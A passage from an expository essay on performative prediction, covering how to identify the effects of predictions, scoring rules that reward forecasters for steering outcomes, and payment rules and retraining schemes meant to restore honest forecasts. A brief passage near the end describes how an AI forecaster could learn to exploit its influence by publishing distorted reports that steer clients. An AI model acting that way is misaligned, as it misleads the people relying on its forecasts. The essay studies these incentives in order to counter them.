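If γ is not zero, then β′ = β and therefore α′ = α. If γ is zero, only the sum α + βξ is identifiable.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and ξ = 1. With γ = 0, the data follow Y = 1.5x. This equation is consistent with a prediction effect of 0.5, but also with an effect of 0 (if α′ = 1.5) or 1.5 (if α′ = 0). With γ = 0.1, the data follow Y = 1.5x + 0.05x², and dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives the correct β of 0.5.

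The analyst can attribute the curve to the prediction only because she has assumed that the direct effect of x on Y is linear. If the true equation were Y = 1.5x + 0.05x² and predictions had no effect, she would see the same data and still conclude that β is 0.5.

### Three ways to make the effect identifiable

**Random predictions.** If the rule includes randomness, people with the same features receive different predictions, and comparing their outcomes gives the effect of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require "output overlap", which means that for each x, the old rule must sometimes have given the predictions that the new rule would give. The outcome equation can have any shape. The lender can evaluate every new rule if the noise can take any value, but only rules close to the old one if the noise is bounded.

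Some organisations already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. For a lender, however, random predictions would mean setting interest rates partly at random. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say we can't currently observe this because of regulation. If the prediction affects the outcome only through a yes/no decision, it can be enough to make that decision partly random instead.

**A rule more complex than the outcome's dependence on x.** This generalises the linear example. The outcome must have the form g₁(X) + αŶ, where g₁ belongs to a known class of functions, such as linear functions, and sums and multiples of functions in the class also belong to it. The rule f must not be a multiple of any function in the class. Suppose that g₁ + αf and g₁′ + α′f both fit the data. Then

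(α − α′)f = g₁′ − g₁.

The right-hand side belongs to the class, so α and α′ must be equal. Otherwise, f would be a multiple of a function in the class.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to hold often, because modern machine-learning models are very flexible. I find it the least convincing of the three. Lenders train their rules to match how outcomes depend on features. If a lender had learned g₁ perfectly before its predictions affected anyone, it would use g₁ as its rule, and the data could not identify the effect of its predictions. The method therefore relies on the rule having errors, and on knowing that the outcome's real dependence on x can't have the same shape as those errors.

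**Discrete predictions.** Suppose a school labels every student with a test score below 50 as "at risk". Students who score 49.9 and 50.1 are practically the same apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at 50 is an effect of the label. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. If the graduation rate approaches 74% from below the threshold and 70% from above, the label raises it by 4 percentage points for students near the threshold.

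To apply this figure to students with scores of 20 or 90, we need a stronger assumption. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome is the sum of a smooth function of x and a function of the prediction, so the label has the same effect on everyone. This assumption would fail if the label led teachers to help students near the threshold but give up on the weakest ones.

*How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) applies the design to a placement score for a first-year writing course. Students with higher scores got better grades and were more likely to pass on the first attempt, but neither outcome jumped detectably at the threshold for labelling students as needing remedial education. Simply comparing students with and without the label would have made the label look harmful, because labelled students had lower placement scores.

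### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the three methods on 195,665 census records from California in 2018, with income as the outcome. The features were real, but the researchers had to simulate the effect of predictions. They fitted one rule to the real incomes and another to randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two would give very different predictions. They then generated outcomes from

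Y = b(X) + αŶ + noise,

where b is a linear function fitted to the original data and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A regression learned from outcomes under the first rule and had to predict outcomes under the second. The researchers compared regressions with and without Ŷ as an input, and repeated each test with 10 random seeds.

The initial prediction rule was linear, with f(X) ≈ b(X), which makes the effect unidentifiable. The regression that included predictions attributed the whole outcome to them and returned (1 + α)Ŷ. Under the new rule, the true average is b(x) + αf_new(x), so this regression is off by b(x) − f_new(x), regardless of α. The regression without predictions returned (1 + α)b(X), which is off by only α times that difference. If α is 0.5, including the predictions doubles the error. Recording predictions and adding them to a regression can therefore increase the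 error when the effect isn't identifiable.

The researchers then changed the rule by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, giving it squares and products of the features as extra inputs, or rounding its predictions to four values. In each case, the regression that included predictions did as well as one trained on data from the new rule, while the regression without predictions did worse.

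In further tests with α = 0.5, even a small amount of noise was enough. These tests also replaced the linear functions with small neural networks, and including predictions then helped once the rule's network had more hidden units than the outcome's network, which had three. With only 5,000 records, the errors became larger and more variable as the new rule differed more from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a rule gradually.

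These results show that ordinary regression can find the effect when the assumptions hold, but the researchers had built the assumptions into the data. In an appendix, they relaxed the assumptions by using a regression with the wrong form. The simulated outcome equalled the prediction with probability p and the person's real label otherwise. On three datasets, including predictions still improved accuracy except when p was very small. However, an accurate prediction correlates with the outcome even if it has no effect, and this correlation can appear as an effect in a regression with the wrong form.

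### Random predictions in practice

Companies considered adding noise to live predictions well before the census experiments. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) discussed a search engine in which many programs use each other's predictions, so engineers can't list all the ways a prediction might affect its own inputs. They proposed adding a small random number to each prediction and checking whether the next prediction for the same item depends on that number. Since the noise is independent of everything else, any such dependence is an effect of the published prediction.

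If the effect is linear, its estimate is the slope from regressing the next prediction on the noise. The standard error is roughly

(natural variation) / (size of the noise × √n),

where n is the number of predictions and both variation and noise are standard deviations. With natural variation of 0.5, noise of 0.25 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is about 0.006. Halving the noise means that the company needs four times as many predictions for the same precision. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the other side of this trade-off, which is that more noise makes the published predictions worse.

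Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 data points from a search engine's logs, to which they had added simulated feedback. Their estimate had approximately the right shape, even though the simulated feedback violated their assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. But the method can't measure the average effect of publishing predictions rather than none, because its data include no period without them. The response function has the same limitation.

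Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for performative effects before training a model. They assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. The coin toss prevents the confounding that a good classifier would introduce by putting people with different prospects into different groups.

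If the outcome has probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, their formula for the necessary number of cases per group is

N = 3.84 × [2s − s²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²], with s = p₀ + p₁,

for a significance level of 5%. To distinguish default rates of 25% and 20%, a lender would need about 536 applicants per group. This is too optimistic, because the formula gives the sample size at which the average result only just reaches significance. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of finding it requires roughly twice as many applicants.

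An epidemic agency that publishes one forecast per year cannot realistically collect that much data. If officials follow the original gradual policy and the agency chooses at random between forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of many infections is 0.58 after a forecast of 0.4 and 0.47 after a forecast of 0.6. According to the formula, the agency would need 158 seasons for each forecast, or more than 300 years in total.

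Gower-Winter and Krempl ran their test on six public datasets, including medical, census and loan data, after adding simulated effects. The test reliably detected strong effects, but for each sample size it usually missed a range of weaker ones. They call these ranges "regions of indistinguishability". They also looked for real effects in data from the Japanese fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Placement had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

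The effect in the men's data was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The result is evidence that layout affects clicks, but it is only an analogy for performative predictions, because an item's position is not a prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the women's data to measure false alarms, which assumes that placement has no effect there, but a high p-value doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that their test can't rule out performativity in general, because it compares averages, and opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

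Randomising separately for each person can also mislead if people affect each other, like the drivers leaving the concert. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a model in which the outcome depends on a person's own prediction and on the average prediction of their neighbours. If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2, raising one person's prediction by one unit raises their outcome by 0.3, while a new rule that raises everyone's prediction by one unit raises it by 0.5. When neighbours are so similar that they receive the same predictions, a regression on ordinary records can estimate the 0.5, as long as one of the other two methods makes the effect identifiable. Adding independent noise for each person would remove this similarity, and the regression would estimate only the 0.3. To estimate the 0.5, an experimenter would have to give everyone in a neighbourhood the same noise.

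### Sampling error when the sample also reacts

Even when an effect is identifiable, an estimate of it from a finite sample is uncertain. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, prove a central limit theorem for settings where predictions change the data. The theorem allows analysts to calculate confidence intervals and test hypotheses. They also combine a small set of observed outcomes with a much larger set of machine-learning predictions. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends confidence intervals to cases where several organisations deploy models that affect the same population.

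In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a company can generalise from an app's existing users to all potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the sample but fails outside it. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on this error and illustrate them with data on assigning people to job training. They find that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it.

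### Estimating the effect before release

Boeken and colleagues show that patients' features and outcomes from before a hospital adopts a prediction system are not enough to determine what effect the system will have. Two models can have the same equation for the outcome while the system is off (D = 0) and different equations once it is on (D = 1). Both then fit the hospital's records, even if one predicts fewer deaths with the system and the other predicts more. A hospital that already uses a system has the same difficulty estimating the baseline risk or the effect of a new rule.

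Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by measuring an additional variable Z that accounts for the way the system affects the outcome. They call X and Z together a domain pivot if, given both, the outcome Y is independent of whether the system is on and which rule θ it uses. For example, Z could be the doctor's choice of treatment, if predictions affect patients only through treatment and nothing outside X affects both treatment and outcome. For a discrete Z, the formula is

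E[Y | X, do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z, do(D = 0)] × P(Z = z | X, do(D = 1, Θ = θ)).

The first factor comes from old records. The second requires data on treatments, but not outcomes, under the new system. Every combination of X and Z that would occur with the system must also occur without it.

Suppose that, among patients with the same features, the risk of death is 10% with treatment and 30% without. Doctors currently treat 20% of these patients, so the overall risk is 26%. If doctors treated 70% after seeing the predictions, the formula gives a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 16%. Releasing the predictions would therefore lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

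To find the 70%, Boeken and colleagues suggest showing the prediction to one doctor and recording which treatment she would prescribe, while a second doctor who hasn't seen the prediction decides what the patient receives. If the system is already in use, a doctor can state her intended treatment, then see the prediction and make her final decision. I think this is the most practical idea in this literature, although doctors may answer differently when their answer doesn't affect the patient's treatment. It also can't show how their trust in the system will change after a year of using it.

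The formula can be badly wrong if doctors base their decisions on something missing from X and Z. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and the doctors can see this but the records don't show it.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated without the system | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of death without treatment | 50% | 10% |

The overall risk of death is 16.25%. If doctors treated everyone after seeing the predictions, it would fall to 12.5%. But 90% of currently treated patients are severe cases, so the recorded risk with treatment is 18.5%. With treatment as the only variable in Z, the formula therefore gives 18.5%, which wrongly implies that the system will increase deaths. Adding severity to Z gives the correct 12.5%.

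Boeken and colleagues prove that the independence condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the graph doesn't guarantee it, there are two models with the same measured distributions but different effects, so no formula that uses only the measured data can be right for both. In a rough version of their construction for a hidden common cause, U is a hidden fair coin worth 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if Z and U differ and 0 otherwise. While the system is off, Z equals U in both models, so Y is always 0. When the system is on, Z is the opposite of U in the first model and a new coin toss in the second. Z is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, but Y is always 1 in the first and is 1 only half the time in the second.

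For continuous variables, Boeken and colleagues estimate the formula by repeated regression:

1. Fit a regression of Y on X and Z to the data that include outcomes.
2. Use it to fill in an estimated outcome for each case in the data from the other regime, which contain X and Z but not Y.
3. Fit a regression of these estimated outcomes on X alone.

The resulting predictor needs only X, so the hospital can stop recording Z once it has trained the model. The same procedure can correct for missing outcomes. For instance, a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but it can use the procedure if X and Z account for which outcomes are missing.

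This is how Boeken and colleagues estimated the effects of −0.47 and +0.47 in their three-epoch example, in each case before releasing the rule. But their printed equations don't meet the condition on combinations of X and Z. Nobody acts in epoch 1, so the effect of acting can't be learned from that epoch's data, and the estimate of −0.47 must rely on other information. To estimate the +0.47, the developers need the risk for people with X above 1/2 when nobody acts, but in epoch 2 someone always acts for these people. The developers can extend a fitted curve from people with lower X, but the estimate then depends on the curve having the right shape.

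Organisations also often fail to record the variable they would need for Z. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk category and a score for each student. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically collected data on what they did with them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large-scale evaluation of such a system, using almost ten years of data. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* cites a forthcoming University of California, Berkeley study as finding no improvement in graduation for students labelled high-risk. If that finding is right, the missing records make it hard to tell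 whether schools ignored the labels or gave students help that didn't work.

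## Scoring and fitting forecasts against the distribution they induce

Even an agency that knows what each possible forecast would cause may not want to publish a correct one. That depends on how its clients pay it. Let q(F) be P(Y = 1 | do(F)), the probability of the outcome after the forecast F. Under the Brier score, −(F − y)², the agency's expected payment is

−(F − q(F))² − q(F)(1 − q(F)).

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second is the penalty for an unpredictable outcome, which is largest when q(F) is 1/2 and zero when q(F) is 0 or 1. A performative forecaster chooses the distribution through her report, so she can also improve her score by making the outcome easier to predict.

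Boeken and colleagues call a scoring rule proper in this setting if a correct forecast maximises the expected score under do(F), and strictly proper if only correct forecasts do. Under the original epidemic policy, no forecast is correct. The agency's best expected score is −0.25, which it gets by publishing exactly 0.5, since that forecast is off by one half whatever happens. Publishing slightly more than 0.5 scores almost the same, although it leads officials to impose restrictions.

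The newspaper that predicts a bank run has three correct forecasts, and under the Brier score it should publish none of them.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The newspaper earns most by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement is an exaggeration, but it makes a run so likely that the newspaper is rarely wrong.

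### Why the best-paid forecast is rarely correct

A short calculation shows that this is typical. Suppose the response function f is smooth and p is a correct forecast, so f(p) = p. If the forecaster changes p slightly, the cost of inaccuracy hardly changes, because a squared error is flat at zero. The cost of unpredictability does change, and the slope of the expected score at p is

−f′(p)(1 − 2p).

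This is zero only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or p is exactly 1/2. Otherwise, the forecaster gains by moving slightly away from the truth in one direction.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any interior forecast (one strictly between the extremes), there is a response function under which that forecast is the only correct one but another report scores better. They also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no interior forecast is both correct and optimal.

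Suppose f(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p, so that the only correct forecast is 0.3. The expected Brier score is highest at p = 0.15, but reporting 0.15 makes the true probability 0.255. The forecaster is then off by 0.105, yet she scores −0.201 instead of the −0.21 she would get by reporting 0.3. If the slope of a linear response were above 1/2, the highest-scoring report would always be 0 or 1.

For the Brier score and a yes/no outcome, the upper bound of Oesterheld and colleagues is

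|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|,

where L is the largest slope of f, as in Banach's theorem. The example meets the bound exactly, since 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. For other rules, the bound is L times the steepness of the honest expected score as a function of the true probabilities, divided by its curvature. If L is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 − L limits the distance from the optimal report to the correct forecast.

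They also simulated 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes each. On average, the optimal report was a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the resulting distribution and 0.15 from the correct forecast. These random functions often gave the forecaster a lot of influence. For polls or other forecasts with weak effects, the bound implies a much smaller error.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes, a client can make the error as small as they like by choosing an exponential scoring rule. However, the rule that keeps the error below 0.01 on their distance measure when L is 1 penalizes the same small misreport about 130,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary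 Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model of yes/no predictions.

### Misreporting the action nobody takes

Conditional forecasts can make a correct answer possible again when Y given A is forecast-invariant, but they don't remove the incentive to misreport. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Let Y = 1 be a success, which has probability 0.5 under action A = 0 and 0.25 under A = 1. The client takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the Brier score of the forecast for that action.

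If the forecaster honestly reports (0.5, 0.25), the client takes A = 0 and the expected score is −0.25. If she reports 0.2 instead of 0.5, the client takes A = 1, and the expected score is

−0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ −0.19.

She earns more because a success with probability 0.25 is easier to predict than a coin toss, but the client ends up with half the chance of success.

The epidemic agency has the same incentive. If officials choose the response with the lower forecast, the correct pair (0.8, 0.25) leads them to impose restrictions and gives the agency an expected score of −0.1875. The false pair (0.8, 0.9) leads them to do nothing and gives a higher expected score of −0.16. The Brier score therefore rewards the agency for steering officials away from an effective policy.

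In both examples, the forecast for the action the client takes is correct, but under a different decision rule it can be wrong too. Suppose the client takes A = 1 only if the forecast for A = 0 is at most 0.4 and the forecast for A = 1 is at least 0.4. The forecaster's best report is then (0.4, 0.4), which leads to A = 1 and scores −0.21, but both forecasts are wrong.

### The impossibility theorem

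Boeken and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this problem in general. Let S̄(F, P) be the expected score of a forecast F when the outcome follows P. Their theorem applies to any rule for which there are distributions P₀ and P₁ and a wrong forecast F̃ of P₁ with

S̄(P₀, P₀) < S̄(F̃, P₁) < S̄(P₁, P₁).

Under this condition, a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome scores higher than a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier score meets the condition with probabilities of 0.5 for P₀, 0.25 for P₁ and 0.4 for F̃, because −0.25 < −0.21 < −0.1875. In his 2026 talk, Boeken explained the condition by saying that some distributions are easier to forecast than others.

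For any such rule, there is a model in which no observationally correct forecast maximises the expected score. This is true even among models in which Y given A is forecast-invariant and the forecast fully determines the action. It is also true among forecast-invariant models in which every action has a positive probability after every forecast.

To prove the deterministic case, let A = 1 lead to P₁ and every other action lead to P₀. The client takes A = 1 if the forecast for that action is exactly F̃, and takes another action otherwise. An honest forecaster reports P₁ for A = 1, so the client takes another action and the forecaster earns S̄(P₀, P₀). If she reports F̃ instead, the client takes A = 1, the outcome is easier to predict, and she earns a higher score, S̄(F̃, P₁).

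The rule with thresholds at 0.4 shows that the failure doesn't require such an exact reaction. A more important limitation is that the theorem rules out only a scoring rule that works for every policy. A client who knows his own policy might still be able to design a payment that fits it.

Random exploration can discourage misreporting, since the client may take the action whose forecast was misreported, but a moderate amount may not be enough. Boeken and colleagues let the client toss a coin between the two actions a third of the time and otherwise follow the rule with thresholds at 0.4. Honesty then scores about −0.24, while the report (0.4, 0.4) scores higher, at about −0.22. In this example, honesty would score higher only if the client tossed the coin more than about 71% of the time.

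### Payment rules that reward honesty

The table shows the results of several payment rules in the example with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, where the client takes the action with the higher forecast. For the weighted score, he instead chooses between the actions by coin toss a third of the time.

| Expected payment | Honest report (0.5, 0.25) | Misreport (0.2, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
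| Client's utility | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility plus 0.2 × accuracy | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minus the divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score weighted by inverse probability | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Brier score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.09 |

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed rewarding the forecaster with the client's utility from the outcome, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. She then wants the client to take the best action, which also addresses the problem that an accurate forecast can lead to a harmful decision. But any report with a higher number for A = 0 gets the same 0.5, so she has no reason to get the numbers right. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a strictly proper accuracy score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a constant Δ that is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so the added score is too small to make a worse action attractive.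 In the table, Δ is 0.2, below the true gap of 0.25, and the accuracy score is 1 − (F − y)².

This rule requires forecast-invariance, a known minimum gap, and a client who always takes the action that looks best given the forecast. The client must also be able to put his utility into numbers. For an epidemic, officials would have to state how many infections they would accept to keep schools open. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises this difficulty and adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or how honestly he reports it.

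**Scoring by the divergence.** For the Brier score, the divergence between a forecast F and the induced probability q is (F − q)². It leaves out the term q(1 − q), so the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. The client doesn't know q, but if n independent cases followed the same forecast and action, he can estimate the divergence from the frequency q̂ of the outcome among them:

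(q̂ − F)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for the random variation in q̂. Suppose that F and q are both 0.5 and q̂ is computed from two cases. Half the time their outcomes agree and the estimate is 0.25, and half the time they differ and it is −0.25, so the average is 0, as it should be for a correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a correct forecast exists, any unbiased estimate gives the right incentive on average, however noisy it is and whether or not the outcome is forecast-invariant.

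This method needs at least two cases for every action that occurs, so a hospital that gives many patients the same prediction could use it, but an agency that publishes one number per season couldn't. When n is small, the payment depends mostly on luck, so a forecaster who dislikes risk may object to it.

The zeros in the table show another limitation. Misreporting the forecast for the action that the client doesn't take no longer improves the score, but it doesn't worsen it either. Similarly, a newspaper paid according to the divergence would earn the same from either of the two correct forecasts for a bank run, 10% and 90%.

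**Weighting by the inverse probability.** Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed dividing the score by the probability of the client's action. If the client takes an action one time in six, its score is multiplied by six, so each action counts equally on average. The forecaster therefore can't gain by making one action more likely. In the table, the honest report earns −0.25 − 0.1875 ≈ −0.44. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if Y given A is forecast-invariant and every action has a positive, known probability after every forecast. This rule is the only one in the table that makes the forecaster strictly prefer correct forecasts for all actions.

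The drawback is that the client must sometimes take actions he believes to be bad. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often can't commit to this and may not know the exact probabilities with which they take each action. Making the bad actions very unlikely doesn't help much, because payments become enormous on the rare occasions when the client takes one.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each with her own score minus the average score of the others. The client believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A = 0. The client takes A = 1, and both receive 0 because their scores cancel. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the client takes A = 0. The forecaster who switched gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

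Exaggerating a bad action's chances of a good outcome fails for a similar reason. If both forecasters do it, the client takes the action, and either forecaster can gain by correcting her own forecast while the other's exaggeration keeps the client's choice the same. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the client takes his preferred action and all forecasts for that action are honest. The client needs only to rank the possible outcome distributions, not to assign utilities to them. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

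The main assumption is that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they have different information, the most favourable forecast will often be the most overoptimistic one, and the client will follow it. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks with eight actions and eight outcomes, randomly changing a network to produce forecasts that disagreed. Training on the zero-sum objective made the forecasts more accurate across all actions and led to better decisions than ordinary training that rewarded influence on the client. This is encouraging, but the networks disagreed much less than experts with different evidence would.

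### Stable and optimal rules

A forecaster who fits a rule to data has to choose between performative stability, which corresponds to honesty, and performative optimality, which corresponds to a high score. Let R(θ′, θ) be the average error of the rule θ′ on the data that result from deploying θ. A rule θ is performatively stable if no θ′ makes R(θ′, θ) smaller than R(θ, θ). Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively optimal if it minimises R(θ, θ), which takes into account that a different rule would induce different data.

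Their example is a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction. The rule predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable and optimal rules give these results when X = 1.

| Rule | θ | Predicted probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
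|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.2333 |

The optimal rule overstates the coin's bias because this makes the coin more predictable. Under squared error, a single forecast is stable exactly when it is correct, and Oesterheld and colleagues show the same for every strictly proper score. Stability is therefore a better target than optimality for a forecaster who wants to be honest.

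Ordinary training also holds the data fixed while fitting a rule, so it doesn't directly reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists ways in which an AI forecaster could come to exploit its influence anyway. For example, the forecaster might search for the report with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best after deployment.

### Why retraining can fail

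If repeated retraining converges, it has found a stable rule. The epidemic agency's forecasts never converge, because no stable forecast exists under the original policy. Perdomo and colleagues give a starker example, in which the outcome is 0 after any forecast of at least 1/2 and 1 after any lower forecast. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. The performative optimum is a forecast of 1/2, which is always off by 1/2.

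Retraining can fail to reach a stable rule even when one exists and the forecast has very little effect on the outcome. In another of their examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ for some small positive ε, and the error is yθ. The only stable value is 0. But if θ starts out positive, the outcome is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1, then to 1, and back again. The error is linear in θ, so even a tiny change in the data can move the best rule from one extreme to the other. A sufficiently curved error function prevents this, which is why their convergence condition includes curvature.

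Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies retraining when the effect of predictions is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is s(x) + βf(x), where f is the deployed prediction and s is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on it. For a video platform, s could be how long people would watch a clip because of its quality. Hardt adds a penalty δf(x)² to the squared error, which pulls predictions towards zero. Each round of retraining then replaces f with

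(s + βf)/(1 + δ),

and this converges if and only if |β| < 1 + δ, unless the first prediction is already the fixed point. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the effect is.

However, the result may be far from a correct forecast. Suppose s is 2 minutes and β is 1.5, so each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit (0, 2, 5, 9.5 and so on). With a penalty of δ = 3, they converge to 0.8 minutes, but people then watch for 3.2 minutes. If β is the same for every clip, the predictions still rank the clips by quality, which may be all the platform needs. A forecaster who publishes probabilities also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because they reward dishonest reports even when forecasts have no effect.

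Hardt also shows how to recover β from three successive rules. Starting from 0 with δ = 3, the predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.6875. The second change is 0.375 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. This works only if the effect is linear and constant over time.

### When one refit is enough

Forecast-invariance makes retraining much simpler. Suppose the agency publishes the probability of many infections without restrictions and the probability with them, and officials sometimes impose restrictions and sometimes don't, whatever the forecast. Many infections follow in 80% of seasons without restrictions and 25% of seasons with them, however bad the current forecast is. With enough data, the agency's next forecast is therefore (0.8, 0.25), and refitting gives the same pair.

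Boeken and colleagues prove this in general. If Y given A is forecast-invariant and every response has a positive probability after every forecast, then fitting the conditional forecast once with a strictly proper score gives a correct and performatively stable rule. The theorem assumes that the family of rules contains the correct forecast and that there is no sampling error, so in practice one refit only gets close to the correct forecast.

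The refitted rule is also performatively optimal, but only if we measure error by the divergence. Under the plain Brier score, a wrong forecast could still score better by steering officials towards the more predictable response. The result therefore resolves the conflict between stability and optimality partly by redefining optimality.

The condition on responses is essential. If officials always choose the response with the lower number, an agency that starts with the false pair (0.8, 0.9) never gets the data to correct the 0.9.

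Choosing the right features can have a similar effect to choosing the right response variable. In *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, Kulynych (2022) uses a causal model in which deploying a rule changes people's behaviour or their environment, and shows that a rule based only on features that directly affect the outcome can remain valid after deployment without retraining. In the example of the families who bought unread books, the prediction failed because owning books was only a sign of doing well at school. If the rule had used time spent reading, and reading improves results, families could have read more without making the prediction wrong.

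Kulynych also states the result for a Markov blanket of the outcome, a set of features that makes the outcome independent of all other variables. This set can include both causes and effects of the outcome. Direct causes seem the safer choice when people can manipulate the features, because faking an effect, such as a symptom, changes its relationship to the outcome. Even direct causes are not enough if the prediction affects the outcome through a variable that the features leave out. For example, if a lender's prediction affects the outcome through the interest rate, a rule based on income would have to include the rate as well.
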